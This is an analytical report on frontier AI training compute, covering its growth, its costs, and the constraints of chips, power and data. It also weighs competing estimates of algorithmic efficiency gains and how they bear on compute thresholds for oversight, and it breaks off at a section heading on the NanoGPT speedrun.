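Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range of four- to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. It has doubled every 5.2 months, and has increased about 10,000-fold among the five largest models.

Much of the growth in training runs came from more powerful supercomputers, and the runs also got longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so the systems' total speed rose about 2.5-fold a year.

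Grok 4's training run is the largest for which Epoch AI lists an estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for a little over 100 days, and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These figures rely on public statements by xAI that were often vague.

At least one later run was probably larger. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for the run. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, as Artificial Analysis notes, and its president, Greg Brockman, declined to discuss the architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

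That figure is plausible. The GPUs were NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which peak at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of peak, 100,000 of them would take about 115 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. The figure is also close to Nesov's outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest runs of 2026.

Even less is publicly known about the training compute of the other leading models. Anthropic hasn't published figures for its Mythos and Fable models, nor has Google for Gemini 4. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* described Mythos in April as one of a new class of larger models, but gave no figure. Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said in a share-offering document quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data center, but didn't say how large the run was.

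The trend of fivefold annual growth is much better documented for 2020 to 2024 than for the period since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. If the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra are right, and no one trained anything larger in between, the record for training compute only doubled in fourteen months. At the old rate, it would have grown more than sixfold.

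A shortage of machines doesn't explain the gap. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If all of it were used to train one model at 40% of peak, it would complete about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said 400,000 GPUs will come online for the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

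### What the spending reveals

Companies are spending billions of dollars on this hardware. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Because the chips also improved, its computing power grew about 17-fold in that time. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to a document that Willison quotes.

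The rest of the industry is expanding too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Shavit and others take AI companies' spending on chips as evidence that the companies believe large-scale training works better than cheaper methods. These companies know more than anyone about the cheaper methods, including from their own unpublished results. If one of those methods produced equally good models, a company could use it to save billions and undercut its competitors, but they all keep buying chips.

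The argument has a gap, because most of this hardware isn't training the next model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). The final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments and other preparation, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). If the proportion was similar in 2025, final runs accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's compute, so the company could still want nearly all its chips even if those runs needed none.

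Customer demand alone could keep spending high. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion this year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. Each calculation was getting much cheaper, but usage was growing faster than the cost was falling.

World capacity is even weaker evidence, because the leading developers use less than half of it. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI at the end of 2025 add up to the equivalent of about 6 million H100s. Epoch AI puts the world total at around 16 million, though it could have been as low as 12 million. The rest serves smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and systems unrelated to chatbots, such as those that choose posts for Instagram feeds.

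A narrower form of the argument avoids these objections. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was so "compute bottlenecked" that it had to drop projects, including its video generator, Sora. Yet it still set aside more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra instead of using them to serve paying customers. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion. That is a small part of $50 billion, but it's money spent specifically on the belief that a bigger run gives a better model.

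### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A company's belief can turn out to be wrong, or at least premature. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took far more compute than its predecessors but was a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*). The next flagship, GPT-5, released that August, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

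Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for all the training that followed. Then they learned to train models to reason through problems at length before answering, and found that adding compute to this training improved performance unusually well. By a rough estimate, the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

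OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got something better still, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. These methods need many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and difficult practice problems that take months to collect. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and a smaller model was ready sooner.

The savings couldn't last, because they came from a part of the budget that had been very small. One estimate cited by Epoch AI had developers increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches it in eight months. From then on, tripling post-training compute at least doubles the compute for the whole run. On this reasoning, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training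 compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run to date.

The episode is thus poor evidence that frontier models are ceasing to need specialized hardware. It does show that the best models can go a couple of years without being the ones trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, Epoch AI found, and some of the largest runs, such as that for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't produce clearly better models than competitors had. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Three times that is 6 × 10^25, so most of the best models in that period would have fallen under the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and Illinois have since adopted.

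### What could slow the growth

Some of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, which have a practical limit of about nine months. Once runs reach that limit, growth will slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

Money is a harder limit. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If they continued to rise at that rate from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025, one run would cost over $70 billion in 2029. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five large cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

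So far, AI companies have been able to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was under $9 billion. Most of the lenders wanted protection, so Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Another $4.5 billion without that promise carried 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit, but it wrote this in August, before AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. Loans that rely on suppliers' guarantees also depend on those suppliers staying financially healthy.

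The leading developers have also increased their computing power by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the total. Epoch AI calculates that two companies starting at 20% and growing at those relative rates would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. To maintain fourfold yearly growth, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1% of gross world product.

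A single training run has more room to grow than a company's total compute. The chips used to train GPT-6 Astra were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or around 1% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. A developer could make its runs much larger by giving them a larger share of its chips, though this would leave fewer for customers and experiments.

The pace of growth depends on physical supply, mainly of chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that chip production in 2025 was limited by the supply of fast memory and by advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the power demand of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every year. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts for its computers in August, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes how xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi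 to get power quickly. Epoch AI estimates that ten gigawatts would support a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. If power keeps doubling every year, the largest site would reach ten gigawatts around the start of 2030.

Data may run short at about the same scale. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 58 trillion tokens of text. A run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP uses 300 trillion, which is roughly the estimated amount of usable public text written by people. Developers can train on the same text several times, generate more with other models, or shift compute to post-training, which uses practice problems instead. None of these fully replaces new human-written text, and Epoch AI lists the supply of good practice problems as another possible bottleneck.

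### If growth slows

If the largest training runs stop growing, the consequences for monitoring will depend on why. If developers run out of money, power or chips, they will still want larger runs, and the best models will still come from whoever has the most hardware. If extra compute no longer improves their models, developers without exceptional resources can catch up to the frontier. The pause in growth around GPT-5 happened partly for this second reason, but it ended when post-training also began to require a lot of compute.

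Even if shortages stopped the largest training runs from growing, faster chips would gradually reduce the number of chips those runs need. If the largest runs stayed at 10^27 FLOP while chips improved 1.6-fold a year, a run that occupied 100,000 chips in 2026 would need about 10,000 in 2031.

A slowdown wouldn't by itself change the cost of training any particular dangerous ability. It might do so indirectly, because developers with less new compute can run fewer experiments and may find better algorithms more slowly.

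## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The largest training runs show how much compute the best model of the year requires, but a government worried about one dangerous ability needs to know how fast the compute for that ability falls once someone has reached it. Most researchers who have tried to measure this think it falls several-fold a year, but their estimates range from under twofold to several hundredfold, partly because they measure different things.

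### Efficiency gains and cheaper chips

With any fixed set of methods, more training compute gives a more capable model. Better algorithms or training data reduce the compute needed to reach the same capability, and the efficiency gain is the factor by which that compute falls. If a capability that took 10^25 FLOP now takes 2 × 10^24, the gain is five.

A developer can also use the gain to move up the graph. With the same 10^25 FLOP, the new methods give a model that the old ones could have produced only with 5 × 10^25. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute. Leading companies mostly use their gains this way, while someone who only wants last year's abilities can take the saving. (The picture assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. For some improvements they aren't, and large runs gain more than small ones.)

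Cheaper chips don't move the line, since they leave the number of operations unchanged. They lower the price of each operation. If better methods cut the necessary compute by a factor *g* each year, and a dollar buys *h* times as much compute each year, then the cost of training a model to a fixed capability after *t* years is

$$\text{cost}(t) = \frac{\text{cost}(0)}{(g\,h)^{t}}.$$

Epoch AI puts *h* at 1.49, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66. It divided the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. With *g* = 3, the cost of a given capability would fall about 4.5-fold a year. A threshold that counts operations would need to fall only threefold a year to keep up, because *h* reduces a developer's cost per operation but not the number of operations needed.

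The improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also works out to about 1.49-fold a year. That is close to the long-run rate for computing in general, which Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports as 1.51-fold a year from 1940 to 2001.

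Performance per dollar varies widely between buyers, which the average doesn't show. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China under American export rules, gives about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much as an H100, but only at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, which outside customers don't get. The measure also multiplies each chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so it leaves out any saving from learning to train with shorter numbers.

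### Two ways to measure the gain

The direct method starts with a capability level, such as a score on a set of tests. The researcher lists the first model to reach that level and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. Fitting a line to those models' compute against release date gives the yearly rate of decline.

This method needs few assumptions but a lot of data, and developers rarely publish their training compute. Many of the trend lines are fitted to three to eight models. Because the list includes a model only if it used less compute than all earlier ones, a single estimate that is much too low can determine the slope. Release timing can also distort the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold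 gain every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

The other method fits a statistical model to many AI models at once, whether or not they perform equally well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, began with a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*. They replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow over time even if the real ones don't:

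$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b t}.$$

Since compute is about 6*ND*, effective compute grows by a factor of *e*^(*a*+*b*) each year. The researchers chose the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the losses of about 180 models.

This uses far more of the data, but it also assumes that progress is steady, equally large for small and large training runs, and equally available to every developer at a given date. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI who worked on both studies, has since called the last assumption clearly false in one of his own papers. Some companies have better algorithms and data than others. The economist Parker Whitfill calculated that, because of this error, the true growth rate could be as little as one-ninth of the paper's estimate.

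### The estimates

The 2024 study covers only the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss on standard collections of text halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The original 95% range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. With updated data, Ho gives the range as 1.5- to 64-fold a year. The familiar figure of threefold a year, which Scher and colleagues use in their treaty proposal, is therefore a historical estimate for pretraining that has always been fairly uncertain.

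Loss on old collections of text is a poor guide to what current models can do, and most tests become too easy within a year or two. The *Rosetta Stone* study addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale of capability. It then assumes

$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{compute}) + b,$$

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of a model's methods. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one set of methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

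Small changes in *k* have a large effect on this result, because the less compute helps, the more of the progress must come from better methods. Estimating *k* from the Llama 2 models alone gives a fourfold gain, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold gain, and the researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. When they estimated *k* from all models together, the gain was 2.7- to 3.5-fold. That range is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate counts some of the methods' contribution as the effect of compute. The direct method, applied to the same scale, gave gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

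*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure closer to practical work. The research group METR tracks the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Within a family of models that shared the same methods, the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.45. At that rate, 3.3-fold growth from compute alone would have required about 14 times as much compute each year. Compute actually grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a yearly gain of about 3.5-fold from better methods. This estimate includes gains from post-training, but its 95% range is about 2- to 37-fold, and the power of 0.45 comes from only two families of models.

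The highest prominent estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, lead author of the treaty proposal. Scher applied the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores that average about ten benchmarks. The median across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with better data was nearly 60-fold. Taking other studies into account, Scher expected 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

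In February 2026, Ho reviewed these studies for Epoch AI and settled on tenfold a year for all training compute, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and warned that his answer might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Models covered | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pretraining only | Statistical model | About 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, updated data) |
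| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| The same study | The same models | Direct | 10× (median) | 2–400× across capability levels |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 2019–2025 | Statistical model | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Direct | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted average) | Mostly 10–100× in alternative analyses |
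| Epoch AI, 2026 | Review of earlier studies | Judgment | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Future costs differ greatly across this range. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million to train. If chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year, then three years later the same ability would cost about $3.8 million with a twofold yearly gain, $30,000 with a tenfold gain and $240 with a fiftyfold gain. The $240 figure is hard to take literally, but far more organizations can afford even $3.8 million than $100 million.

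A higher rate also shortens the longest training run worth attempting, because a developer who waited for better methods would sooner overtake one who had started earlier. The formula that gave a limit of about nine months assumed a threefold gain. With a tenfold gain and current chip trends, the limit would be a little over four months.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Two OpenAI models provide a useful check because they used about the same amount of training compute. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6*ND* rule. gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model released in August 2025, scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and greater training compute can't explain the improvement.

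Converting the difference in scores into an efficiency gain requires an estimate of how much compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. Epoch AI based its estimate on the other GPT models that don't reason at length before answering, whose MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute. If matching gpt-oss-20b with the older methods would have taken 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 used, efficiency rose about 2.4-fold a year over a little more than five years. If it would have taken 1,000 times as much, the gain was 3.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's range is two- to fivefold a year, or about 40 to 4,000 times overall.

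This comparison partly avoids the problem of unknown compute figures, but it covers only one pair of models and one test. The newer model can reason before it answers, so it may use more compute per question. It may also have learned partly from a larger model's outputs, which would add compute that the comparison doesn't count.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about whose progress to measure. Scher distinguishes catching up, which means matching an existing model's ability with less compute than that model took, from frontier progress, which is how much further the leading developers could go with a fixed amount of compute. Followers have an advantage because they know that the ability is achievable, may be able to read how others achieved it, and can often train on the outputs of existing models (distillation). Scher's estimate includes models known to have been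 made by distillation, while the main *Rosetta Stone* estimate leaves them out.

The relevant rate for monitoring a known dangerous ability is how fast the compute needed to match it falls, whatever methods later developers use to reduce it. Frontier progress matters more for predicting when an ability will first appear.

The estimates also depend on how each study treats post-training. The 2024 study leaves it out, so it misses the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models. A study covering 2023 to 2025 includes that whole gain, which may not recur. The later studies also tend to include the benefits of post-training in capability scores while leaving most of its compute out of the totals. That made little difference when post-training was about 1% of the compute, but it exaggerates the gain for recent models whose post-training takes much more.

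Higher running costs also offset some of the savings in training. Scher checked the headline rate against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. That is equivalent to about a fortyfold reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model costs more to use, because it writes many more tokens for each answer at a similar price per token.

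Another difficulty is that the first model to reach a level may have used more compute than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute to reach one of Scher's capability levels. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth as much. This implies a rate of 30,000-fold a year at that level, which raises the weighted average, even though no one discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model that critics considered inefficient, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The median is therefore the safer figure, though both remain well above threefold.

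Tuning models to benchmarks can also inflate these estimates. Developers increasingly train for the skills that well-known tests measure, and test questions leak into training data, so a newer model can match an older one's score without matching it elsewhere. Ho thinks this calls for only a modest correction, because models carry over much of what they learn to other tasks. A larger limitation for policy is that the estimates come mainly from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and none tracks the compute needed to help someone cause large-scale harm.

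### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, that these rates misdescribe what has happened. He estimates that, excluding the transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and training data, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He credits mixtures of experts with a two- to threefold improvement, five other well-known changes with less than 1.5-fold together, and further tricks with perhaps twofold. Byrnes has never trained a language model and presents the figures as rough.

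He thinks the threefold rate in the 2024 study comes largely from its method. Suppose developers adopt the transformer in 2018, when it is *N* times as efficient as its predecessor, and change nothing else until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, it might be 10*N* times as efficient by then because training runs are larger. The extra factor of ten would appear in the statistical model as seven years of progress, even though the algorithm hadn't changed. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the idea that a few changes whose advantage grows with scale account for most of the measured gain.

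Byrnes also doubts an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold improvement a year. Over seven years that would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds implausible for algorithms alone. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' peak speed, drop to 40% after buying more chips because they are harder to coordinate, and then get back to 60% through clever programming. The company might record a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips should record none.

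Byrnes's own check uses nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests one way to split the saving: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that makes better use of the chips, and eightfold from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, so on this split the compute fell 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, well below most of the published rates. The split is guesswork, though, and models of GPT-2's size are much smaller than the ones that worry governments.

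Better algorithms and better data both reduce the compute needed to train a given capability, so they affect a training threshold in the same way. The source of a gain does affect who can use it. Anyone can download the educational web pages that nanochat trained on, but the exercises that AI companies commission from paid experts are private. If much of the gain depends on private material, outsiders will catch up more slowly than the companies' own progress suggests.

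Ho accepts much of this criticism. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer one a million times as efficient. He doesn't believe design changes could explain so large a gain, and attributes most of it to better data. But he notes that some studies still find very fast gains after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data (text written by other models). Models also improved considerably in 2025 while training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by larger training runs alone.

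### Faster matrix multiplication

Most of the compute in training goes to matrix multiplication, so a faster method could in principle reduce the compute needed for every model. The ordinary method takes about 2*n*³ operations to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. Mathematicians have found methods with a smaller exponent, so the number of operations grows more slowly as the matrices get larger.

The exponent describes what happens as matrices become extremely large, and it leaves out a constant factor. Suppose, for illustration, that a method takes *c* × *n*^2.25 operations. It then saves work only if

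$$c < 2\,n^{0.75}.$$

A model with 2 trillion parameters and 120 layers would have matrices with about 37,000 rows, so *c* would have to be below about 5,400. Developers divide these matrices among chips, and for a piece with 4,000 rows, *c* would have to be below about 1,000. A method with a small exponent can still have a constant above these limits. Methods with exponents near 2.37 have constants so large that they are useless for any matrix a computer could store.

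Even a method with a small constant may save little time in practice. Volker Strassen's 1969 method replaces eight half-size matrix multiplications with seven, so each application saves at most an eighth of the work. It also needs extra additions, which move a lot of data for little arithmetic. AI chips are poorly suited to this because they do ordinary matrix multiplication very quickly and are often limited by how fast data reaches their circuits. Such methods can also increase rounding errors, which matter more when training uses low-precision numbers. A smaller exponent alone is therefore not a reason to lower estimates of training compute. If someone found a method that saved work at the matrix sizes used in training, every training run would immediately need fewer operations, including runs below a compute threshold.

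### The falling price of running models

Another widely quoted figure is that AI gets 13 times cheaper every year. It comes from *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, and measures the price of using models rather than the compute needed to train them. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date, taking into account both the price per token and the number of tokens used. Since 2023, the price of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter.

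According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, OpenAI's o3 could answer 81% of the doctoral-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond test in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004. Costs fell more slowly for other tasks, by 39–43% a quarter for games and 50–52% for mathematics, according to Pplware. There is therefore little reason to expect the cost of every dangerous ability to fall at the same rate.

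Epoch AI earlier analyzed only the price per token and found that it fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The new measure also includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

Prices also depend on more than the cost of training. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the first company to offer an ability can charge a premium until competitors arrive, so a falling price doesn't show that production costs fell as fast. Prices also fall as chips and the software that runs the models improve. A developer can even lower the price of an answer by using more training compute, if it trains a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

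The report finds that the decline slows with time, which may be its most useful result for long-term forecasts. Just after a model first reaches a score, the price falls by an average of 66% a quarter, equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. No one has shown that training compute follows the same pattern. If it does, rates measured soon after an ability first appears, as many of Scher's are, will be too high for predicting the cost of training a model with that ability several years later.

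## Whether efficiency gains reach small training runs

Some of the most important improvements in training methods save a lot of compute in large runs but little in small ones. Published rates of progress are usually calculated as if a better method improved every run by the same factor. In practice, a leading company's efficiency could grow several-fold a year while a group with a few dozen chips gains far less. This difference matters to inspectors because they are most likely to miss small runs.

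### Lines with different slopes

On a graph of a model's avoidable loss against its training compute, with both axes in powers of ten, each set of methods gives a falling straight line, and a better method gives a lower one. If the new line is parallel to the old one, the method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so a method that cuts it to a third at 10^18 FLOP also does so at 10^26. If the new line is steeper, the method is a scale-dependent improvement: the gap between the lines widens as compute increases, so the factor saved grows with the size of the run.

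The best-documented example is the transformer. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs on the same web text at a range of sizes, with transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. To match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. At about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. (A revised version of the paper raises the smaller figure to 7.9.)

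The researchers' fitted lines for avoidable loss are 86.2 × *C*^−0.093 for the transformer and 39.7 × *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM. Solving for the compute at which the two losses are equal gives the transformer's efficiency gain in a run of *C* FLOP:

$$G(C) \approx 6.2\left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{0.39}.$$

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.5. The advantage is about 90-fold at 10^18 FLOP and would be more than 10,000-fold at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

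Most of the other improvements they tested were small. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced newer components with older ones, one at a time. The newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, saved 17% of training compute. A newer way of marking word order saved 44%, and the choice of schedule for adjusting the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference. Multiplying the separate results for four components predicted a 3.4-fold gain, but replacing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.3-fold. The researchers' explanation is that an older component works worse among newer ones that don't suit it, so testing components one at a time exaggerates the benefit of each. The lines for the 2017-style and modern transformers were also almost parallel, which means the modern design's advantage changed little with scale.

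They found one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale, by calculation rather than experiment. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had advised spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla work corrected that advice. The two recipes perform about equally well at 10^20 FLOP, but above that the older one wastes more and more compute.

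For a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. They attribute a factor of 846 to replacing LSTMs with transformers and a factor of almost 10 to the Chinchilla correction. All other changes together contribute a factor of about 2.5, including a twofold gain from mixtures of experts, which they estimated from other studies. The two largest changes account for 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply.

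This attribution depends on extending the lines to runs a million times larger than the largest transformer runs in the experiments, which took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The central estimate of the total gain up to 2023 is 3,360-fold, but in a sensitivity test, changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter moved it to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The growth from sixfold to 26-fold is better supported because it lies within the range tested.

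Gains from other changes may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixtures of experts. One put the gain at sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10^20, but both found that it grows with compute. Nobody has measured the gain at different scales for the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, though there are signs that it works poorly in small models. Filtering the training data may show the opposite pattern. One paper that Forethought cites found that filtering helped small runs, but that with enough compute it was better not to filter at all.

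### What a small developer gains

Forethought calculated that the 21,400-fold gain shrinks to 155-fold if the training run stays at 10^18 FLOP throughout. At that scale, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the transformer, which anyone could adopt after 2017. A developer already training small transformers in 2018 would have become about 1.3 times as efficient from the later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps twice as efficient again from mixtures of experts. Together, that is less than a threefold gain in seven years, excluding any gains from better data and post-training.

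The calculation is different for one particular dangerous ability. Suppose the ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods, and someone finds a method with a steeper line that reaches the same performance with a hundredth of the compute, 10^24 FLOP. Everyone who can afford a run of that size benefits, including developers who could never have attempted the original one. A second improvement of the same kind would save less, because it would apply to a run of only 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed for the ability keeps falling, but more slowly as the run gets smaller.

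Abilities that transformers reached first also already benefit from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so that gain can't be repeated. A historical average that includes the switch therefore overstates how fast the compute needed for these abilities will fall, unless researchers find an equally important improvement. Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs might stay effective for longer than a threefold yearly decline in required compute implies.

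But the switch to transformers can't explain the median rate of 16-fold a year that Scher found for MIRI, because his data start in 2023, when transformers were already standard. If that rate is even roughly right, most of the gains came from other sources, such as better data, post-training or learning from other models' outputs.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

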